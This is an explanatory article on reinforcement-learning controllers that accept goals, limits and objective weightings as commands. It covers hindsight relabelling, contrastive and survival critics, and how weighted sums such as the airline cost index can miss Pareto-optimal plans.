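# Learned control policies that take goals and preferences as commands

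## What it means to command a learned controller

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns, by trial and error, to make decisions that earn a high score. Engineers use it to train controllers for drones, small aircraft and walking robots. They define the score, let the controller practise (mostly in simulation, often for millions of steps) and keep the behaviour that scored well. A controller trained this way normally does one job, but goal-conditioned and preference-conditioned controllers can do a family of jobs because they take commands as well as sensor readings. A command is any input that specifies what somebody wants at the moment, such as a waypoint, a speed limit or the importance of fuel relative to time.

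Suppose a quadrotor, a drone with four rotors, has learned to race round a course as fast as its motors allow, and its owner now wants a gentle lap. The controller has no setting for this. As Bauersfeld, Kaufmann and Scaramuzza (2022) note in *User-Conditioned Neural Control Policies for Mobile Robotics*, a standard neural controller can only carry out the task it was trained on. Model predictive control (MPC), an older technique, can handle the change. An MPC controller uses a mathematical model of the vehicle to predict, at each time step, where candidate sequences of actions would lead. It searches for the sequence that best meets its objective within the set limits, applies the first action and starts again. If the owner lowers the permitted acceleration, the next search uses the new limit.

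*Synthesis of Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* (Reiter, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2025), a survey of both techniques, lists adaptability as inherent in model predictive control (MPC) but as requiring retraining in reinforcement learning. Changing the cost function or operating range may require entirely new training data. The survey also explains why MPC isn't used everywhere. The common kind needs a model smooth enough for an optimizer to work with, and for nonlinear vehicles the search often has no guaranteed upper limit on its running time, whereas a neural network computes its output quickly and in a predictable time.

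One workaround is to train a separate controller for each way of flying. *A Heuristic Approach for Performance Tuning in RL-based Quadrotor Control* (2026) describes baseline, acrobatic and inspection controllers, each trained for 6 million steps. This works for three styles, but a fourth requires another training run, and an operator who wants something halfway between inspection and acrobatics has no controller to select.

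### One aircraft and one reward

Marquis and Farhood (2026), in *Learning Families of Fixed-Wing Aircraft Control Policies with Hypernetwork-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, simulate a small uncrewed aeroplane that has to follow a path through wind and gusts. Every 0.04 seconds the controller issues an **action**, *a*, consisting of four numbers for the elevator, aileron, rudder and throttle. The **state**, *s*, is everything about the situation that affects what happens next, such as the aircraft's position, attitude, velocity and rotation. A real controller receives only noisy measurements of the state, in this case 34 numbers, which include the aircraft's errors relative to the path. Strictly speaking, these measurements are observations, but many formulas in the field use *s* for whatever the controller receives.

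After each action the simulator computes a **reward**, *r*, a number that rates the step. Marquis and Farhood build theirs mainly from nine terms. Each term is largest when one error is zero and shrinks exponentially as that error grows. The maximum is 0.5 for a term measuring position error along one axis, 0.2 for an error in roll, pitch or course, and 0.1 for an error in rotation rate. A position term falls to about 0.35 at one metre off the path along its axis and to about 0.08 at five metres. Other terms reduce the reward when a control surface nears the end of its travel or moves abruptly.

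A controller that grabbed the best immediate reward at every step would fly badly, since a sharp correction now can spoil the next ten seconds. So training aims at the **return**, the sum of all rewards from now on, with later ones counting for less:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The **discount factor** γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count. With γ = 0.99 and 25 steps a second, a reward four seconds away counts for about 37 per cent of an immediate one. Discounting also keeps the sum of rewards finite when the task has no natural end, as *Introduction to Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out.

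The **policy**, written π(a | s), is the function that maps the controller's input to an action, or to a probability for each possible action. It is usually a neural network, and training adjusts its parameters to maximize the expected return.

After training, the engineers use the network without the reward. The figures 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 expressed somebody's opinion that staying on the path matters more than flying smoothly, and that opinion is now encoded only across the network's parameters. An operator who would accept looser path-keeping in exchange for a smoother ride therefore cannot change the trade-off. The operator can still supply a different path, because the path reaches the network through the error readings, and in that sense a tracking controller already takes a simple kind of command.

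### The command as an extra input

A **goal-conditioned policy**, π(a | s, g), takes a target *g* as well as the state *s*. The simplest way to build one is to append the target to the observations, so the aeroplane's network would receive its 34 numbers plus, say, two for a waypoint.

The command has to be both an input to the policy and part of the reward, which becomes r(s, a, g). If an engineer appends a target heading to the observations but keeps the old reward, the best policy under that reward ignores the heading, and training will tend towards that policy. In each practice episode, the training program therefore draws a command, passes it to the policy and scores the flight against it. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *What is Essential for Unseen Goal Generalization of Offline Goal-conditioned RL?*, define the objective as the expected return averaged over a distribution of goals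 as well as over starting states. A drawback is that goals rare or absent in that distribution contribute little or nothing to what the policy learns.

Other extra inputs can look just like a command to the network. Marquis and Farhood give their controllers six numbers that describe which control surface has jammed and at what angle. A jam changes how the aircraft responds but not the reward, while a command does the reverse. Colas, Karch and colleagues (2020), in *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, likewise define the multi-goal problem as a family of tasks that differ only in their reward functions.

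The idea goes back at least to *Learning to Achieve Goals* (Kaelbling, 1993), which presented DG-learning, an algorithm for goals that change. In a moderately large artificial environment with random outcomes, DG-learning did better than Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action, and what it learned for one goal transferred well to others.

A **preference-conditioned policy**, π(a | s, w), takes a weighting *w* in place of the target. The reward is now a list with one entry for each objective, such as time, fuel or noise. The weighting is a list of non-negative numbers that sum to one. Training commonly multiplies each reward entry by its weight and adds up the results, which is called linear scalarization. In *One Policy, Many Styles* (2026), a paper on humanoid robots, the aim is a single set of network parameters that a user steers by changing *w* at test time.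 According to *Controllability in preference-conditioned multi-objective reinforcement learning* (de las Heras Molins, Yalcinkaya and colleagues, 2026), the weighting may even change mid-episode without retraining.

This gives a learned controller an interface like MPC's, but the two respond to commands differently. When an MPC controller receives a new command, it solves a new optimization problem, and the quality of the solution depends on its model and solver. A conditioned policy evaluates the same fixed function at a different input, so how well its output serves the command depends on what the function learned to do at that input.

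### What obedience means for a goal, a limit and a weighting

A **goal** names a state to reach or hold. Yang and colleagues give a reward of 1 whenever the relevant part of the state is within a set tolerance of the target, and 0 otherwise. Changing the tolerance changes the command, and a policy that can reach a waypoint to within fifty metres may fail to reach it to within five. For a heading or speed that the aircraft should keep, the natural measure is the size of the error over time. Either way, the goal covers only part of the state. A position alone doesn't specify the aircraft's speed or orientation on arrival, so an operator who cares about those has to include them in the goal or the reward.

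A **limit** is something the policy must stay under or keep out of. It makes sense only together with a task, since an aeroplane can obey any speed limit by staying parked. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2023) formalise this in *Constraint-Conditioned Policy Optimization for Versatile Safe Reinforcement Learning* by adding a cost that accumulates whenever the vehicle does the unwanted thing. The policy receives a threshold ε and should earn the highest return it can while keeping its expected total cost at or below ε, for every ε in some range. They note that most existing methods for safe reinforcement learning fix the threshold during training, which leaves the operator with the same problem as the racing drone's owner.

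Because that definition limits only an expected value, a policy can comply with a command while exceeding the limit on some flights. Suppose the command allows an aeroplane at most ten seconds per flight banked beyond 45 degrees. A policy that exceeds 45 degrees for thirty seconds on every fourth flight, and never on the others, averages seven and a half seconds and complies. Reiter and colleagues distinguish this kind of budget from a hard constraint, which must always hold, and a chance constraint, which must hold with high probability. Some designers use a still softer limit, a penalty inside the reward. Bauersfeld and colleagues do this for a quadrotor policy that takes a thrust ceiling as its command. The policy can still exceed the ceiling, and training may well favour doing so if the penalty is small compared with the reward from the extra thrust.

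A limit can be more than a single number. *AnySafe* (2025) describes a safety filter, a module that steps in when the vehicle is heading for failure. This filter takes a description of what counts as failure as an input at run time.

A **weighting** is the hardest of these commands to check. One flight can't show whether the aircraft followed "time 0.7, fuel 0.3", because no particular state or total would confirm it. Ideally the policy would deliver the best attainable weighted sum of returns, on the Pareto front (the set of outcomes in which no objective can improve unless another gets worse), but nobody knows the best attainable sum for a real aircraft. A tester can instead raise the weight on fuel, fly again, and see whether consumption falls. De las Heras Molins and colleagues use "controllability" to mean the degree to which changes in preference yield the desired changes in behaviour.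 The term has an older meaning in control theory, where it concerns which states the inputs to a system can reach. They also warn that a policy can do well on the usual scores even when the weighting has no effect on its behaviour.

### Four ways a command can be new

The *training range* of a policy is the set of commands it practised, together with the situations in which it practised them. An operator will eventually step outside that range, and how they do so matters. The two simplest cases are known as *interpolation* and *extrapolation*. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) uses these terms for environments that differ from those in training ("zero-shot" means without further practice).

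**Between practised values.** The aeroplane practised holding 15, 20 and 25 metres per second, and the operator commands 18, so the controller must interpolate. Designers usually count on this. *AnySafe*, for example, samples its constraints widely during training in the hope that the filter will learn to interpolate between them. When training draws speeds at random from a continuous interval, almost every speed later commanded within that interval is new in this mild sense.

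An operator may command a speed outside the range practised in training, such as 11 or 30 metres per second. The controller must then extrapolate, and the training flights may be a poor guide to how the aircraft physically behaves. Near the stall, for instance, a wing no longer responds as it did at 15 metres per second. Whether a command falls outside the range can depend on how the designers represent it. If training covered headings from 10 to 350 degrees, a heading of 355 is outside the range when given as a plain number. Marquis and Farhood give their network the sine and cosine of the course angle, to avoid the jump in value at the full circle, and in that form 355 degrees lies between 350 and 10.

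**A new pairing of familiar situation and familiar goal.** Suppose that during training the aeroplane flew only between neighbouring quarters of a survey area, starting and arriving in every quarter at some point. The operator now sends it to the diagonally opposite quarter. It has never flown between this start and this destination, though it knows both. *Is Temporal Difference Learning the Gold Standard for Stitching in RL?* (Bortkiewicz, Pałucki and colleagues, 2025) studies this case, which it calls stitching because the obvious solution joins two flights that the policy learned separately.

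Changing the command in mid-flight can also create new pairings of state and weighting, even without a long route. De las Heras Molins and colleagues note that training programs typically draw one weighting per episode and keep it to the end. If an operator switches from "save time" to "save fuel" halfway, the aircraft may then be low, fast and steeply banked, a state that a fuel-saving flight would seldom or never have reached. Training included both that state and that weighting, but perhaps never together.

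**A new mixture of familiar objectives.** The aeroplane's controller was trained on flights scored only on time, only on fuel or only on noise over a village, and the operator asks for all three at equal weight. The generalisation survey describes a similar case, *combinatorial interpolation*, using physics instead of objectives. Training varies friction between 0.5 and 1 while gravity stays at 1, then varies gravity over the same interval while friction stays at 1. A test with both at 0.5 combines values that occurred only separately in training. The survey adds that the test would be easier if training varied the two together, which suggests training the controller on mixed weightings as well.

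The equal weighting is numerically an interpolation between the practised ones, but commands that are close together can call for very different behaviours. The flight that counts only time may go straight over the village at full throttle, and the one that counts only noise may take a wide detour. The best compromise could be to cross the village high up with the throttle back, which resembles neither and may not have occurred in any practice flight.

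## Training a policy to reach any commanded goal

The width of a policy's training range depends on which commands it practised and what it learned from them. When the commands are goals, learning is the hard part, because an untrained controller misses nearly every goal. Most methods for training goal-conditioned policies are ways to learn from failed attempts.

### A reward that pays only on arrival

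Goal-conditioned training adds a *goal space*, a *goal distribution* and a map *m* from states to goals to the usual states, actions and rewards. The goal space contains every goal that somebody may command, such as all headings from 0 to 360 degrees. The goal distribution sets how often each goal comes up during training. The map *m* returns the goal that a given state satisfies. For example, if the goals are headings and an aeroplane is climbing, banked and pointing north-east, *m* takes its full state and returns 45 degrees.

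The usual reward r(s, g), which Yang and colleagues also use, is 1 when m(s) is within the tolerance of *g* and 0 otherwise. Some papers use 0 and −1 instead, which makes the return the negative of a discounted count of the steps spent away from the goal. Neither version requires the designer to decide how much reward a near miss should get.

The drawback is that the policy may never receive a reward during training. Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017) show this in *Hindsight Experience Replay* with a task equivalent to setting a row of *n* switches. Each action flips one switch, the goal is a random pattern of on and off, and an episode lasts *n* actions. Thirteen switches have 8,192 patterns, and one episode can visit at most 14 of them, so random flipping finds the target at best once in about 585 episodes. With 40 switches, the best case is about one in 27 billion. A deep Q-network,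 a version of Q-learning that uses a neural network, solved the task with up to 13 switches but no more. Bonuses for visiting unfamiliar states don't help, because the policy already visits varied states and there are too many to search.

One remedy is a reward that rises as the distance to the goal shrinks. Distance-based terms work for tracking tasks such as the path following of Marquis and Farhood. They are harder to get right when the controller has to do something else first, such as flying away from a waypoint to get around a hill. Andrychowicz and colleagues tried several distance-based rewards on a simulated robot arm that had to push, slide or lift an object to a target, and none of them worked. They suggest that this is because the reward differs from what they wanted, which was an object near the target at the end, and because it penalizes clumsy early attempts. Some of their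 policies learned not to touch the object at all.

### One value function for every goal

Many reinforcement-learning algorithms learn a *value function*, an estimate of the return to expect from a given state, or from a given action in that state. Schaul, Horgan and colleagues (2015), in *Universal Value Function Approximators*, gave this function the goal as a further input, so that a single network estimates Q(s, a, g), the return from taking action *a* in state *s* and pursuing *g* from then on. After a recorded step from *s* to *s′*, the training program moves the estimate towards

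r(s′, g) + γ · max Q(s′, a′, g),

where the maximum runs over the next actions *a′*. The target uses the network's own estimate for the next state, a practice known as bootstrapping. The program can apply this update for any *g*, whatever the policy was pursuing at the time, so one second of flight can inform the estimates for many headings. Kaelbling's algorithm of 1993 already shared experience between goals in this way. A neural network adds the possibility that learning about heading 60 also improves the estimate for heading 62.

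Schaul and colleagues used two networks, called encoders, one to turn the state into a short list of numbers and the other to do the same for the goal. A simple operation such as a dot product combines the two lists into a value. To train the encoders, they arranged known values in a table with a row for each state and a column for each goal, compressed the table into one short list per row and per column, and taught the encoders to reproduce those lists. In a small grid world, this was about ten times faster than training the whole network at once. When they held back half of the goals from training, the network produced useful behaviour for the other half too. In a harder test, they held back every goal in one of four rooms. The policy scored 24 per cent in that room, on a scale where random behaviour scores 0 and optimal behaviour 100 per cent.

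Bootstrapping across goals also tended to be unstable, and Schaul and colleagues had to slow the learning or restrict the form of the output. Later methods kept the goal input, and often the twin encoders, but dropped the table. But none of this solves the shortage of reward. If no recorded step earns a reward, a network that outputs zero for every state and goal satisfies the update perfectly.

### Turning misses into hits

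Andrychowicz and colleagues solved that problem by changing the goal after the episode. Suppose the training program commands an aeroplane flying due north to turn to heading 90, with a tolerance of 5 degrees. The aeroplane turns steadily for four seconds, taking 25 actions a second, and finishes on heading 60. Its heading is not between 85 and 95 degrees at any of the 100 steps, so the episode's return is zero.

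The program now copies the record of the failed turn, changes the commanded 90 to 60, and recalculates the rewards. It can leave the rest unchanged because the command affected which actions the policy chose but not how the aircraft responded to them. The turn succeeds in the copy, where the last nine steps lie within 5 degrees of the goal and earn 1 each. With γ = 0.99, the return from the start of the turn is about 3.5.

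The program stores both versions, then trains the policy with an *off-policy* algorithm, which can learn from actions that the current policy would not have chosen under the current command. Andrychowicz and colleagues compared several ways to pick the substitute goals. The best was to pair each step with four or eight states that came later in the same episode. For example, the program might store a step at heading 12 with the goals 20, 33, 47 and 58 as well as the original 90. Using more than eight substitutes made the results worse because the commands the policy actually received became too small a share of the data.

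With relabelling, the deep Q-network handled 50 switches instead of 13. On the robot arm, a standard algorithm for continuous actions (DDPG) solved none of the three tasks without relabelling and nearly mastered all of them with it. On a physical arm, the lifting policy succeeded in two trials out of five. After retraining with a centimetre of random error in its simulated measurements, it succeeded in all five. *Hindsight policy gradients* (2017) applied the idea to a different family of algorithms. In a similar switch task, ordinary training still produced excellent policies with 8 switches, but hindsight had a clear advantage with 16.

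The network learns directly from the relabelled turn that these control movements, from this start, bring the aircraft to heading 60. It can learn about heading 90 only indirectly. It may generalise a little from 60 to 65, a later attempt at 90 may then reach 70, and 70 becomes the next substitute goal.

The method also introduces biases. Suppose a gust supplied the last 20 degrees of the turn. The program chose 60 as the goal because the aircraft ended there, so the copy attributes the whole turn to the controls. On a calm day the aircraft ends at 40 with the same controls, but the program relabels that flight with 40, so it doesn't count as a failure to reach 60. Only flights on which 60 was the real command, or was chosen as the goal without regard to the outcome, can correct the estimate. Lei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *GCHR*, list several methods that reduce the bias by adding planning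 or further learning, but these require more computation and make training less stable.

Relabelling also concentrates training on outcomes the policy already produces. An aeroplane that tends to drift right will collect many examples of reaching goals on the right and few on the left. In the extreme case, a robot arm never touches the cube it should push, so every substitute goal is the cube's starting position and the arm "succeeds" by leaving the cube there.

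### Imitating relabelled flights

A relabelled flight is also a demonstration of how to get to wherever it went. *Goal-conditioned supervised learning* (GCSL) uses it as one and does without a value function. From each recorded flight it takes a state, the action that followed and a state *g′* from later in the flight. It then adjusts the policy to make the recorded actions more probable, maximizing the average of

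log π(a | s, g′).

This is ordinary supervised learning, which is more stable than bootstrapping and needs no reward, but it copies good and bad routes alike. If the aeroplane reached heading 60 by turning left through 300 degrees, plain imitation treats every one of those left-turn actions as correct for the command "60". Weighted variants multiply each term by a number that reflects how good the action seems to have been, for example by favouring actions that reached the goal sooner.

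Zhang, Wurzberger and colleagues (2025) argue in *Autonomous Learning from Success and Failure* that reweighting still discards information. The flight that ended on 60 is evidence that its actions were a poor way of reaching 90, but imitation never uses that evidence. Their method imitates the actions under the relabelled goal and also learns from experience how close any two states are in travel time. If the learned closeness of headings 60 and 90 is 0.1, training moves the estimated chance that those actions achieve 90 towards 0.1. They report that this matches or beats leading methods based on imitation and on hindsight replay.

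Lei and colleagues keep the value function and supplement it with imitation. They also draw the policy for a commanded goal towards the actions it would take for other goals visited on the same flight, which gives the policy actions to try from states that have never led to the commanded goal. Imitation alone has performed worse on hard control problems. In *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL*, Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2025) found that GCSL achieved nothing meaningful with a simulated humanoid or in a large maze.

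### Scoring an action by where it leads

*Contrastive Learning as Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Eysenbach, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) shows how to learn the value function without bootstrapping or calculating rewards. The method trains a *critic*, the network that rates actions while the policy learns, to distinguish states that actually followed an action from states picked at random.

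The critic again has two encoders, one for a state and action together and one for a goal, and its score f(s, a, g) is the dot product of their outputs. For a positive example, the program pairs a recorded step with a later state from the same episode. It draws the gap between them at random, with short gaps more likely. With γ = 0.99 the average gap is about 100 steps, or four seconds of the aeroplane's flight. For a negative example, it pairs the step with a state that followed another randomly chosen step. Training raises the score of positive pairs and lowers that of negative ones. The later state serves as a relabelled goal. Eysenbach and colleagues say their result shows that hindsight relabelling can be a complete learning algorithm, whereas earlier work had used it as an addition to one.

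They prove that the ideal critic is

f(s, a, g) = log [ p(g | s, a) / p(g) ].

Here p(g | s, a) is the probability of finding the vehicle at *g* in the future after action *a* in state *s*, with nearer times counting for more, and p(g) is how common *g* is among all recorded futures. Suppose heading 60 makes up 2 per cent of all futures in the data, 6 per cent of those after a right bank from the present state, and 1 per cent of those after a left bank. The score, log(p(g | s, a) / p(g)), is log 3, or about 1.1, for the right bank and log 0.5, or about −0.7, for the left, so the policy learns to bank right. Dividing by p(g) shifts both scores equally and doesn't affect the choice.

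One weakness is that the recorded futures come from flights under many different commands. The 6 per cent measures how often a right bank led to 60 whatever command the aircraft was then following, not how often it would lead there if the policy kept pursuing 60. To prove that the method converges, Eysenbach and colleagues had to add a step that discards some training examples.

### Distances that depend on direction

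A contrastive score ranks actions but has no natural unit. Another family of methods learns the time needed to get from one state to another, and *quasimetric* value functions build two facts about travel time into the network. The time can depend on direction, since an aeroplane may descend 300 metres in one minute and need three to climb back. It also obeys the triangle inequality, so if the fastest flight from A to B takes 40 seconds and the fastest from B to C takes 50, the fastest from A to C takes at most 90, because the aeroplane could go through B.

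A network with this structure satisfies the inequality for every set of states, including sets not seen in training, which should help when an operator commands an unfamiliar journey. *ChronoSRL* (Bohlinger and Peters, 2026) traces how researchers first designed such networks, then found ways to train them to estimate the shortest possible times, and later showed that contrastive learning can also yield a quasimetric. The inequality only limits the estimates, though, so if the estimate for A to B is wrong, the bound on A to C is wrong as well.

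### Choosing what to practise

All of these methods need a person or program to choose the commands for each practice episode. The simplest way is to draw them evenly from the whole goal space. Andrychowicz and colleagues found that their robot arm learned faster when trained on many goals than on one, and they recommend training on several even when only one matters.

Including easy goals in training can make hard ones learnable. At first the same group could train the arm to lift a box to a point in the air only if half of the episodes began with the box already in its grip. They later found that this was unnecessary if some of the targets lay on the table, where the arm only had to push the box.

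A *curriculum* makes such choices systematically by raising the difficulty as the policy improves. Relabelling provides a mild curriculum, because the substitute goals get farther away as the policy learns to reach farther, but it does not change which commands the policy receives. Other methods choose commands at the edge of the policy's current ability, because the policy learns little from goals it always reaches and gets no reward from goals it never reaches.

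Duan, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Demonstrations via Capability-Aware Goal Sampling*, use recorded expert demonstrations to find the edge of what the policy can reach. Their program, Cago, counts how often the policy has come close to each state in a demonstration. It finds the last state whose count exceeds a threshold, for example 100 visits, and draws the next goal from a window around it, for example 10 per cent of the demonstration's length either way. If that state is number 240 in a demonstration of 600 steps, the next goal lies between steps 180 and 300. The policy goes to that goal, and a second policy that imitates the expert then takes over and explores further. Duan and colleagues report faster learning and better final performance than other methods that learn from demonstrations.

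Cago suits a long task with a known route. A controller that must accept any heading or waypoint also needs practice away from the expert's route, and a curriculum that concentrates on frontier goals can provide too little practice on commands that operators will use often. The goals sampled near the end of training should therefore cover the commands that the policy will receive in use.

### Deeper networks

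For years most reinforcement-learning networks had between two and five layers, while language and image models had hundreds. Wang and colleagues tested whether depth would help contrastive learning. They used ten simulated tasks with a robot arm, a four-legged "ant" and a humanoid, gave no demonstrations, and scored each policy by how many of an episode's 1,000 steps it spent near the goal. To keep deep networks trainable they added shortcuts around blocks of layers and rescaled the signals inside each layer. The gains from 4 to 64 layers were large:

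| Task | Steps near goal, 4 layers | Steps near goal, 64 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Arm, pushing a cube (easy version) | 308 | 762 |
| Ant, big maze | 61 | 441 |
| Ant, U5 maze | 1 | 61 |
| Humanoid, open ground | 13 | 649 |
| Humanoid, U-shaped maze | 3 | 159 |
| Humanoid, big maze | 0.06 | 59 |

The ratios can mislead, since the humanoid in the big maze improved about a thousandfold and still spent only 6 per cent of its time at the goal. The open-ground humanoid is more impressive. With 4 layers it threw itself towards the target and fell, but with 16 it walked there upright.

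Performance often jumped at a particular depth, and in the U-shaped maze it kept improving up to 1,024 layers. Training at that depth took 134 hours, compared with about 3 hours at 4 layers. At 256 layers, the humanoid learned to vault the maze wall. This was a legitimate solution because the goal specified only a position, not a route, but it would surprise an operator who expected the humanoid to walk around the wall.

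Wang and colleagues also tested whether deep networks learn more from the same experience or only collect better experience. They had one network collect all the data and trained both a deep and a shallow network on it. The deep learner clearly beat the shallow one when the collecting network was deep, but both did badly when it was shallow. Depth therefore improved both learning and data collection, and extra capacity could not make up for places the collecting network had not visited.

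The benefit of depth depended on the learning method. Algorithms that bootstrap their values gained nothing beyond four layers, with or without hindsight relabelling. One quasimetric method got worse or no better with depth. A contrastive method with a quasimetric network improved, but performed poorly in one maze. Depth also helped little when contrastive learning used only a fixed set of recordings, and performance dropped sharply in two of three such tasks. An aircraft developer with only logged flights and no good simulator is therefore unlikely to see the gains in the table.

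### Arriving and staying

*Unifying Goal-Conditioned RL and Unsupervised Skill Learning via Control-Maximization* (Modirshanechi, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three ways to reward a policy for reaching a goal. The policy can earn reward for every step it spends at the goal, only for being there at one exact time, or once for arriving before a deadline. For an aeroplane, these resemble holding a heading, meeting an arrival slot and passing a waypoint. The paper proves that the best policies for the three rewards can differ even in the same environment. In its example, a person has to cross a river and can either jump, with an 8 per cent chance of success from one spot, or take a slower bridge. Jumping is the only sensible choice if the deadline is too short for the bridge route, but the bridge is better when there is more time.

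The same problem arose in practice in *Survival Reinforcement Learning* (Nguimatsia Tiofack, Le Hellard and colleagues, 2026). The critic in that paper is based on survival analysis, the statistics of waiting times. For each future step, it predicts the chance that the vehicle reaches the goal at that step, given that it hasn't reached it earlier. A failed attempt is useful without relabelling, because a flight that hasn't reached heading 90 after 100 steps shows that reaching it takes longer than 100 steps.

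If a critic values only early arrival, the policy learns to rush. The humanoid trained with 32-layer networks reached its target in every test episode, but it lunged at full speed and fell over, so it spent almost no time there. The success rate did not reflect this failure. Nguimatsia Tiofack and colleagues redefined arrival as a run of consecutive steps at the goal. With a run of 32 steps, the humanoid slowed down as it approached and stayed for nearly 600 of 1,000 steps. Their 32-layer networks clearly beat 64-layer contrastive ones in seven of 12 tasks. In a maze enlarged to four times its usual dimensions, they still succeeded more than 80 per cent of the time, while the contrastive method fell below 30 per cent.

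Bohlinger and Peters's ChronoSRL keeps the survival critic and also trains the distance between its two encodings to match travel time. With γ = 0.999, a goal reached after 500 steps should lie at a distance of about 0.5, and one the vehicle did not reach within 1,000 steps should lie at a distance of at least 1. In all four ant mazes, a four-layer ChronoSRL critic learned faster than every rival at any depth up to 64, in about a fifth of the computing time of a 64-layer rival. A better training signal can evidently provide much of the benefit that earlier work got from depth in those mazes. The humanoid tasks needed eight layers. The comparison used 100 million steps per run, fewer than Wang and colleagues had used in the three hardest mazes, so it is better evidence about speed of learning than about the older method's final performance.

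ChronoSRL trains the policy using the learned distance along with predictions of how likely the robot is to reach the goal and how long it will remain near it. It needs these predictions because travelling time is measured only for successful journeys, so a risky action that occasionally works can look as good as a dependable one. When Bohlinger and Peters let the policy follow the distance alone, it learned nothing.

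On these simulated movement tasks, contrastive and survival critics have replaced the 2017 combination of hindsight replay and DDPG as the strongest approach, though they still take their training goals from states reached later in the same episode. A hand-designed reward still gave better results when Bohlinger and Peters trained a simulated four-legged robot to follow commanded velocities, a task much closer to flying a commanded speed than a maze is. PPO, a standard algorithm that they trained with a designed reward and twice as many steps, tracked the forward command to within 0.07 metres per second. Without a designed reward, ChronoSRL had an error of 0.1 to 0.2, and the other methods had errors of 0.3 to 0.6, with two of them learning only to fall in the commanded direction. ChronoSRL also needed a built-in trotting pattern to get started, and it failed on robot-arm tasks in which the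 object rarely moved. A designed reward therefore remains the safer choice for a commanded speed or heading, where the error is available at every step. Learning from achieved goals is more useful when success is rare and nobody knows how to score partial progress.

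## What a weighting of objectives can and cannot select

A goal such as heading 90 describes the outcome itself, while a weighting of time against fuel describes only how to compare outcomes. Given a weighting, the policy has to produce the outcome that scores best. Some reasonable outcomes never score best under any weighting when the score is the usual weighted sum, so even a perfectly trained policy would never produce them. An example with three flight plans shows why.

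### Three ways to fly one trip

Suppose an airliner can fly a short route in exactly three ways. Plan A takes 60 minutes and 3,000 kg of fuel, plan B takes 66 minutes and 2,800 kg, and plan C takes 70 minutes and 2,500 kg.

With several objectives, the reward for each step is a *vector reward*, a list with one entry per objective. If each step lasts a minute, the first entry is −1 for time, and the second is minus the kilograms of fuel burned in that step. Without discounting, plan A's rewards add up to a return of (−60, −3,000).

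One plan *Pareto-dominates* another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. Plan B would dominate a plan that took 66 minutes and used 2,900 kg of fuel. None of A, B and C dominates another, because among them the plans that use less fuel take longer, so all three lie on the Pareto front. Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues explain in *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) that the front is the right set to search when we know only that users like more of each objective. Choosing among A, B and C requires more information about what the operator wants.

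### The airline cost index

Airlines have supplied that information to their aircraft for decades as a single number, the *cost index*. Airbus' *getting to grips with the cost index* (1998) defines it as the cost of a minute of flight divided by the cost of a kilogram of fuel. If an extra minute costs $40 in wages and maintenance and a kilogram of fuel costs 80 cents, the index *k* is 50 kg per minute. The flight management computer then looks for the speeds that minimize

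cost = fuel + k × time.

An index of zero gives the flight that burns least fuel, and the maximum setting gives the fastest one. Airbus's table for the A319 and A321 runs from 25 to 80 kg per minute, depending on an airline's costs. Across that range the three plans compare as follows:

| Plan | Time (min) | Fuel (kg) | Cost at k = 20 | Cost at k = 50 | Cost at k = 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 3,000 | 4,200 | 6,000 | 7,800 |
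| B | 66 | 2,800 | 4,120 | 6,100 | 8,080 |
| C | 70 | 2,500 | 3,900 | 6,000 | 8,100 |

A comes first when *k* is above 50 and C when it is below 50. B never comes first, because it beats A only when *k* is under about 33 and beats C only when *k* is over 75.

A graph of fuel against time shows why. The straight line from A to C falls by 50 kg for every extra minute and passes through 2,700 kg at 66 minutes. B burns 2,800 kg in the same time, so it lies above the line. Plans with the same weighted sum of time and fuel lie on a straight line, and changing *k* changes its slope. Whatever the slope, a line moved up from below reaches A or C before B. A front that bends away from the corner of low time and low fuel, as this one does, is *concave* there, and many papers call it non-convex.

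The cost index is an example of linear scalarization, which combines objectives into a weighted sum. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) calls this by far the most popular choice for multi-objective decision problems. A *convex coverage set* is a set of policies that contains at least one best policy for every weighted sum. Here it consists of A and C, while the Pareto front also includes B.

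The right index changes with prices. According to Jeppesen's *Flight Deck in Focus* (2026), crews enter the index before departure and keep it until the aircraft parks, and most operators use one index for a whole fleet. Yet Hong (2026) reports in *Airlines are trading nearly 23% higher ticket prices for emptier planes* that the price of jet fuel has risen by more than 90 per cent since February. If the cost of time stayed the same, a 90 per cent rise would cut an index of 60 to about 32, and plan C would replace plan A as the best of the three.

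### Weights are not percentages

Because the weights in a weighting sum to one, they look like percentages. Suppose the score is *w* × minutes + (1 − *w*) × kilograms. Dividing by 1 − *w* turns this into the cost index formula with

k = w / (1 − w).

Plan A is selected only when *k* is above 50, which means a time weight above 50/51, or about 0.98. An operator who commands "time 0.7, fuel 0.3" sets *k* to 2.3 and gets C, the slowest plan. Even a time weight of 0.95 gives C. If the designers had recorded fuel in tonnes instead of kilograms, A would be selected at any time weight above about 0.05.

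The cost index depends on units in the same way. Roberson (2007), in *Fuel Conservation Strategies*, defines Boeing's version as dollars per hour divided by cents per pound, so an Airbus index of 50 equals about 66 on Boeing's scale. Speed also doesn't rise evenly with the index. In Roberson's example for a Boeing 757, the cruising speed is Mach 0.778 at an index of 0, Mach 0.794 at 70 and Mach 0.847 at 9,999. The first 70 points therefore cover almost a quarter of the speed range.

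Designers commonly handle differing units by normalizing each objective, for example so that the best available value becomes 0 and the worst becomes 1. Time then becomes (minutes − 60) / 10 and fuel becomes (kilograms − 2,500) / 500, so A scores (0, 1), B scores (0.6, 0.6) and C scores (1, 0). The switch between A and C now happens at a time weight of 0.5 instead of 0.98, which is much closer to what an operator would expect. Still, no weighting selects B, because rescaling the axes leaves it on the worse side of the line between A and C. At equal weights, for example, B scores 0.6 and the other two score 0.5.

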